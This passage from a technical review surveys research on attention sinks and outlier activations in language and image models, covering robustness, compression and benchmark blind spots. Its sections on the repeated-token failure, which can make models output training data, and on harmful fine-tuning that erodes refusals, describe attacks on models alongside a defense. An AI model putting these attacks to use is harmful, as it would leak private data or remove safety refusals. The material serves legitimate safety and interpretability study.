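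In the GPT and Pythia models, the outliers appear at every token. This makes them residual sinks, although Fahradyan and colleagues call them massive activations. They also found large values at every token in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. In one of the vision transformers, the outliers appear only on the extra token the model uses to classify the image.

Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model makes predictions. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, so a large value protects only the token that carries it. A vision transformer needs to protect only the token it uses for classification, but a language model predicts the next word at each token, so it would need to protect them all.

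By the same reasoning, a massive activation at the first token would not directly protect the tokens after it. Fahradyan and colleagues note that Llama 2 does not have large values at every token, and they leave its robustness for future work. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how removing the first token's massive activation affects robustness, and more about the effect of removing residual sinks.

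Residual sinks can survive gated attention, so the 2-billion-parameter models that Qiu and colleagues trained with and without GatedNorm would make a better comparison than models that differ only in gated attention. If outliers protect a model only by moving its vectors away from boundaries, the version with GatedNorm should be easier to attack. If outliers protect it through rescaling, GatedNorm may provide the same protection, and the two versions could be equally robust.

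### Earlier evidence from image models

Earlier work had linked outliers to another kind of robustness in CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 39 image models on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, and on five related sets that include sketches and unusual views of objects. A model is robust in this sense if its accuracy holds up on the related sets. The test doesn't measure adversarial robustness, because nobody designs these images to fool a particular model.

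Crabbé and colleagues looked for outliers by measuring the kurtosis of each model's final image vector. They found outliers in most of the robust CLIP models but in none of the non-robust models. Some of the CLIP models with outliers were ResNets, so the pattern wasn't limited to transformers.

However, outliers don't seem to be necessary for this robustness. When the researchers fine-tuned the CLIP models on ImageNet, the outliers disappeared and robustness declined, but almost all the models kept a significant part of it. CLIP models trained on a smaller collection of ImageNet photographs and captions had neither outliers nor robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and varied training data produces both the outliers and the robustness. If so, removing the outliers wouldn't necessarily make a model less robust.

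Experiments with class selectivity come closer to testing cause and effect, because they change a property of the neurons during training. A class-selective neuron responds much more strongly to one type of image than to others. Such neurons are attractive for interpretability because they are easy to describe. If a neuron's average activation is μ₁ for its preferred class and μ₂ for the rest, its selectivity is

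$$\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\mu_1+\mu_2}$$

A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added average selectivity to the training loss to encourage or discourage it. Discouraging it in a ResNet raised accuracy on a small version of ImageNet from 51.6 to 53.6 percent, while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Encouraging it lowered accuracy, to about 25 percent at the strongest setting. They also checked whether the network had moved its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Even the most selective combinations became less selective, so such a move can't explain the whole change.

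The effect on robustness depended on the kind of disturbance. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the networks on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, and on adversarial attacks. Discouraging selectivity raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5 to 17 percent but made the networks easier to attack. Encouraging it made them harder to attack but left accuracy on corrupted images unchanged or lowered it. Neither change much affected accuracy on unaltered photographs chosen because other models misclassify them.

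Leavitt and Morcos report that misleading gradients can't fully explain the adversarial result. They also found that training a network to resist PGD attacks made its neurons more selective. Their experiments cover only image classifiers, so we can't assume that language models face the same trade-off. But they show that a change meant to make neurons easier to interpret can improve one kind of robustness and harm another, which a single robustness score wouldn't show.

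### When the sink itself is the weakness

Attention sinks can also make a model fail. If a prompt repeats one word many times, some language models stop repeating it and produce unrelated text, occasionally including passages from their training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the circuit that creates the sink.

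Llama 2 identifies the first token by its output from the first attention layer, which contains no information from other tokens. A long run of the same word produces almost the same output as a single copy, because the average of many identical value vectors is that same vector. The copies' positions don't change their value vectors, since Llama 2 encodes position only in queries and keys. The model therefore gives later copies massive activations, as it does first tokens. These copies then attract heavy attention, which disrupts the text that follows.

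Yona and colleagues prevented this in three models by taking a neuron that triggers the massive activation and holding it at its ordinary level for every token after the first. The original sink stayed in place. On five standard benchmarks, Llama 2 7B's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 percentage points. Mistral 7B lost 0.5 to 1.1 points on all five, and the first Llama model lost 1.8 points on a test of truthfulness. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, but Mistral's small, consistent decline suggests that the patch may slightly harm that model's performance.

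The patch is more useful than a filter for repeated words, because other sequences can trigger the same circuit. But it doesn't remove the underlying difficulty of telling a long run of identical tokens from a single token. Yona and colleagues found that some words don't cause the failure, and they couldn't explain how the extra sinks lead a model to reveal training data.

This weakness is a reason to replace sinks, but a replacement wouldn't necessarily be safer. A learned sink isn't attached to any token in the text, so the model couldn't mistake repeated words for it. The model might still develop massive activations at the first token for another reason, though, and could then make the same mistake. Repeating the experiment on models with learned sinks or gated attention would show whether the failure disappears.

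### Using sinks to resist harmful fine-tuning

Sinks may also be useful for safety. Companies often let customers fine-tune a chatbot on their own data, and even a small share of harmful examples can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by controlling how strongly each attention head attends to its sink.

Their method uses harmful requests paired with two kinds of answers, ones that comply and ones that refuse. For each head *h*, they measure the average attention that other tokens give to the sink and subtract the refusal figure from the compliance figure. The result is the head's sink divergence, *d*. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the loss whenever the divergence is positive:

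$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max(0,d_h)$$

where *H* is the number of heads and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a head gives the sink 60 percent of its attention when the answer complies and 55 percent when it refuses, it adds 0.05 to the sum. If the percentages are the other way around, it adds nothing. The penalty therefore doesn't remove sinks, and a head can satisfy it by attending more to the sink when the answer is a refusal.

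Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on 1,000 examples, mostly math problems, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to new harmful requests:

| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe answers, Surgery | Math accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Math accuracy, Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
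| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% | 8.2% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 11.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% |

Surgery also reduced unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B on two other sets of harmful requests, from 28.8 to 9.5 percent and from 30.9 to 13.0 percent. But it has to be tuned carefully. Raising λ from 300 to 500 barely affected Llama but nearly doubled Qwen's unsafe answers to 22.2 percent. With a learning rate ten times higher, Llama gave unsafe answers 23.3 percent of the time and solved only 6.2 percent of the math problems.

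The results show that the method works in these tests, but they do not show that sinks cause harmful behavior. Liu and colleagues base the causal claim partly on an experiment in which they switched off heads with positive or negative divergence. They conclude that switching off the heads with positive divergence makes the model less harmful, but one sentence in the same passage reports the opposite.

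The penalty also gives the model extra information about which answers are harmful and which are refusals. Applying the same kind of penalty to another internal measure, such as the length of each head's output, would show whether the defense depends on sinks or only on some internal contrast between the two kinds of answers. If it depends on sinks, a model trained without them would need a different version of the defense.

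## Which losses would standard benchmarks miss?

A model's average loss and multiple-choice scores can hold steady while it becomes overconfident, fails on rare inputs or gets worse at using long prompts. Research on model compression has documented several problems of this kind, but few of the studies that removed sinks or outliers tested for them. Their findings of no harm are usually based on average loss, and sometimes also on a handful of benchmarks.

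### How an average hides damage

Perplexity can hide the loss of a rarely needed skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and a modified model gives those tokens a probability of 1 percent instead of 90. The loss on each of them rises by 4.5 (the natural logarithm of 90), but the average loss rises by only 0.0045. A perplexity of 10.10 becomes 10.146, and both figures round to 10.1. If the modification also slightly improves the other 999 predictions, the average loss can fall.

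A benchmark can miss a rare failure if it contains none of the texts that trigger it. GPT-2 XL without normalization layers failed on 3 of 10,000 texts. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 74 percent chance of containing no failures, and a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one requires about 10,000 texts.

### Right answers, wrong confidence

A multiple-choice test records only which option gets the highest score. Doubling all the scores therefore leaves every answer unchanged:

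| Option | Score | Probability | Doubled score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 61% | 4 | 85% |
| B | 1 | 22% | 2 | 12% |
| C | 0 | 8% | 0 | 2% |
| D | 0 | 8% | 0 | 2% |

Suppose a model gives these scores on many questions, and its first choice is right 61 percent of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its expected calibration error is zero. After the doubling, its accuracy is still 61 percent but its confidence is 85 percent, so the calibration error is 24 points. A company that has a person check every answer below 80 percent confidence would go from checking all of these answers to checking none, and the 39 percent that are wrong would go out unreviewed.

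Overconfidence raises average loss. If the original probabilities were accurate for all four options, the doubling raises the loss from 1.05 to 1.27. But loss also depends on how well the model tells likely answers from unlikely ones, so an improvement there can cancel the effect of worse calibration.

### Longer texts and longer answers

Benchmarks with short prompts can miss damage to attention. In a head where the one relevant token has a score of 10 and all others have a score of 0, the relevant token gets 99.5 percent of the weight among 100 other tokens and 18 percent among 100,000. If a modification lowers its score to 8, its share falls to 97 percent in the short text and 3 percent in the long one. The standard and gated Qwen models likewise scored almost the same on long texts until the researchers extended their context.

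Written answers are a harder test than multiple choice because errors accumulate over many steps. If a solution takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99.8 percent of the time solves 90 percent of problems. If its accuracy per step drops to 99 percent, it solves 61 percent. This could be part of why pruning sink heads hurt Qwen3 4B so much more on math problems than on multiple-choice tests.

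### Using the prompt versus recalling facts

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* that damage to attention can also be selective. They tested models on tasks that depend on information in the prompt, such as passkey retrieval, where the model has to find a number in a passage of filler text. They compared these with questions about facts the model learned in training, such as whether a certain city is in a certain country.

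The large values in this study are not massive activations. They occur in the queries and keys inside each head, not in the residual stream. For head *h* and dimension *d*, Jin and colleagues combine the query entries of all tokens *t* and call the result massive if it is more than five times the average over the head's *D* dimensions:

$$M_{h,d}=\sqrt{\sum_t Q_{t,h,d}^2}\;>\;\frac{5}{D}\sum_{d'}M_{h,d'}$$

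The same definition applies to keys. These values are present from the first layer on, and Jin and colleagues found them only in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys. GPT-2 does not have them, although it does have massive activations.

To disrupt the large values, the researchers replaced the largest entry in each head's queries and keys with an average while the model read the prompt. They left the model alone while it wrote its answer. As a control, they replaced small entries instead. These are the accuracies of Llama 3 8B, in percent:

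| Task | Unchanged | Small values replaced | Large values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey retrieval, up to 1,024 tokens | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 95.4 | 95.4 | 11.0 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 76.9 | 77.4 | 4.0 |
| Algebra questions (AQUA) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 9.7 |
| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| Facts about sports | 95.0 | 94.5 | 74.5 |
| Facts about art | 93.5 | 93.0 | 64.0 |

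Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern. Factual recall also got worse, but testing it alone would have greatly understated the damage.

Some of the damage seems to be a failure to answer rather than a loss of understanding. Guessing whether a review is positive or negative would score about 50 percent, so a score of 11 suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. Its text on this task also became very repetitive. The control is also weak, because replacing a small value with a small average hardly changes anything.

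A test with a false premise gives better evidence of selective damage. Jin and colleagues told the models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave the real-world answer about half the time, and clearly more often when their large values were disrupted, presumably because they then ignored the false statement. A model that had merely stopped working would not give the real-world answer more often.

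The result might still involve attention sinks. The large values are concentrated in the slowly rotating dimensions, and Chen and colleagues traced most of the sink's score to slowly rotating entries of its key, so disrupting those entries may have weakened the sinks. That would do the most harm in long prompts, where more irrelevant tokens can receive the freed attention, and the film reviews are much longer than the questions about cities. Putting the factual questions after a long, irrelevant passage would show how much of the difference comes from length.

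The type of ablation matters here too. When Jin and colleagues replaced Llama 3's large values, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 4.0 percent with the average as the replacement, 1.6 percent with zero and 2.7 percent with the minimum. They conclude that the choice of replacement makes little difference. But their average covers the whole set of queries, so it replaces each large value with a typical small one. Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its own average, which is still large, and this did no harm. It is therefore unclear from the GSM8K figures whether Llama 3 needs the variation in its large values or only their size. GPT-2 lacks these values but can still complete a sentence with the right name from its prompt, so a model trained differently may not need them.

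### Equal accuracy, different answers

Quantization is a more realistic test, because engineers use it on models in everyday use. Jin and colleagues found that GPTQ, a quantization method that gives large values no special protection, reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the two math tests to about three quarters of its original level but left its factual recall almost intact. AWQ and SmoothQuant, which do protect large values, preserved both math accuracy and factual recall.

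The loss can also be concentrated in some languages. When Qiu and colleagues stored the 24B model without GatedNorm in 4 bits, the multilingual math test MGSM accounted for more than a third of the total decline across 11 benchmarks. Its score fell more than twice as much as the score on similar problems in English.

Even when a model's score on a test stays stable, many of its answers can change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with their originals question by question. Six quantization methods changed accuracy by at most 2 percent on seven tests, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong, which they call flips.

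Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because wrong answers are easier to change. When a model is wrong, its first and second choices tend to be closer in probability, so a small disturbance is more likely to change its answer. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap between the two probabilities averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

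At those rates, if the original model got 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right, about 30 right answers would become wrong and about 53 wrong answers would change. If a third of those 53 landed on the correct option, about 18 would become right. Accuracy would fall only from 60.0 to 58.8 percent, although 48 answers had switched between right and wrong. The net loss of 12 is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

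Perplexity can stay the same when a model's predictions change. For example, a model's perplexity on two tokens is 2.5 whether it gives each a probability of 0.4 or gives one 0.2 and the other 0.8.

Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance between the two models as well as their scores. Besides flips, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the original probabilities *P* with the new ones *Q*:

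$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

In their experiments, flips and divergence rose and fell together almost perfectly, but this need not hold for every modification. Doubling the scores in the earlier example gives a divergence of 0.22 without causing any flips. Divergence is therefore the better measure for testing changes that could affect confidence, such as removing normalization.

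A large distance shows that a model has changed, but not that it has become worse, and Dutta and colleagues describe flips only as a warning. They did find some signs that quantization made models worse. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 graded out of ten, Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at full precision and between 6.80 and 7.23 after quantization. The 4-bit version also failed to begin a story with the sentence it was given. But the grading is noisy, and one quantized version of Llama 2 13B scored higher than the original. *Divergent Token Metrics*, also from 2024, argues similarly for comparing generated text token by token, because perplexity and accuracy don't accurately reflect the text's quality.

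Flips are harder to interpret when researchers train the two models separately, as they do in suppression and replacement experiments. Two standard models that start from different random weights will also disagree on many questions, so the number of flips between a standard and a sink-free model means little without the number between two standard models for comparison.

### What the removal studies measured

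This table lists the main studies that removed or restricted sinks, outliers, normalization or connections in language models. An empty cell means the measure is not among the study's main results.

| Study | Change | Average loss | Benchmarks | Calibration | Rare failures | Long context | Robustness to attack | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shangwen Sun and colleagues | Gates, other normalization | Yes | | | | | | |
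| Qiu and colleagues | Clipping, GatedNorm | Yes | 11, GatedNorm only | | | | | |
| Qiu, Wang and colleagues | Gated attention | Yes | 6 | | | Yes | | |
| Liang and colleagues | Penalty on large values | Yes | | | | | | |
| Park and colleagues | Different optimizer and normalization weights | Yes | 10 | | | | | |
| Vemula | Second residual stream | Yes | | | | | | |
| Chen and colleagues | Stored keys and values | Yes | 8 | | | | | |
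| Baroni and colleagues | No normalization layers | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Gao and colleagues | Few nonzero weights | Yes | Simple code tasks | | | | | |
| Draye and colleagues | Few attention edges | Yes | Several | | | | | |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | Outliers set to zero | Accuracy instead | | | | | Yes | |

The GPT-2 study is the only one with results on calibration and rare failures, and it found problems with both. The only test of robustness to attack used ablation, so nobody has compared the robustness of a standard model with that of one that never developed outliers. The evidence on long texts comes from one pair of models.

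The last column is empty throughout. Companies turn a language model into a chatbot by training it further, and GPT-OSS shows that a model with learned sinks can go through this process, but a controlled comparison is missing. A gate with a value of 0.01 passes back only a hundredth of the gradient to its head, so fine-tuning might not easily reactivate a head that the gate has almost shut off. But a sink that takes 99 percent of the attention weakens the gradient to the head's value vectors by about as much. Refusals need a separate test because Liu and colleagues found that some heads attend to the sink differently when a model refuses a harmful request.

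Wider tests don't uniformly favor keeping sinks and outliers, and so far designs that supply a substitute have usually done well on them. The gated model that Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained on 3.5 trillion tokens beat the standard one on all six benchmarks, two of them in Chinese, and its advantage was largest on long texts. GatedNorm improved 10 of 11 scores in both the 7B and the 24B model. In both, the only score that fell was on a multilingual version of MMLU, by 0.4 and 0.2 points respectively. Differences that small could be noise, but a repeated decline on one test is worth checking with more training runs. The outlier-free model that Park and colleagues trained without gates, however, fell behind its baseline in longer training.

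### A more demanding test

A better experiment would combine precautions that existing studies have mostly taken one at a time:

1. **Train matched versions.** These should include a standard model, one with the pattern suppressed and one with a replacement, all with the same data and number of parameters. Each needs its own best learning rate, or the comparison may repeat the dispute over Dynamic Tanh.
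2. **Compare them at equal loss.** A model with a higher loss tends to do worse on most tests, which would obscure any selective damage. Vemula also compared versions at equal loss, to make sure that an outlier didn't appear only because one version was trained a little better or worse. The compute each version needed to reach that loss should appear alongside, because a sparse model may match a dense one only at great expense.
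3. **Repeat each version with several random seeds.** Suppose the final loss typically varies by 0.003 between identical runs. With three runs of each version, the uncertainty in the difference is still about 0.0025, almost as large as the effect of clipping a gated model.
4. **Measure more than the average.** The tests should cover calibration, the worst losses on at least 10,000 unfiltered texts, retrieval at several text lengths, written solutions in several languages, resistance to attack, and performance after the same fine-tuning.
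5. **Ablate with both zero and the mean.** The mean should be the value's own average at that position. If it does damage too, the model needs more than a constant.
6. **Look for outliers that have moved.** Researchers should apply Vemula's measures to the vector that normalization actually receives, and also check for large values spread across several dimensions.

Three versions with three seeds each would take nine training runs. Qiu and colleagues ran about twice as many configurations for their main comparison, mostly with 2-billion-parameter models and 120 billion tokens each. The experiment is therefore feasible at that scale, but it would be much harder to repeat at 1 trillion tokens, where the gap in Park and colleagues' results appeared.
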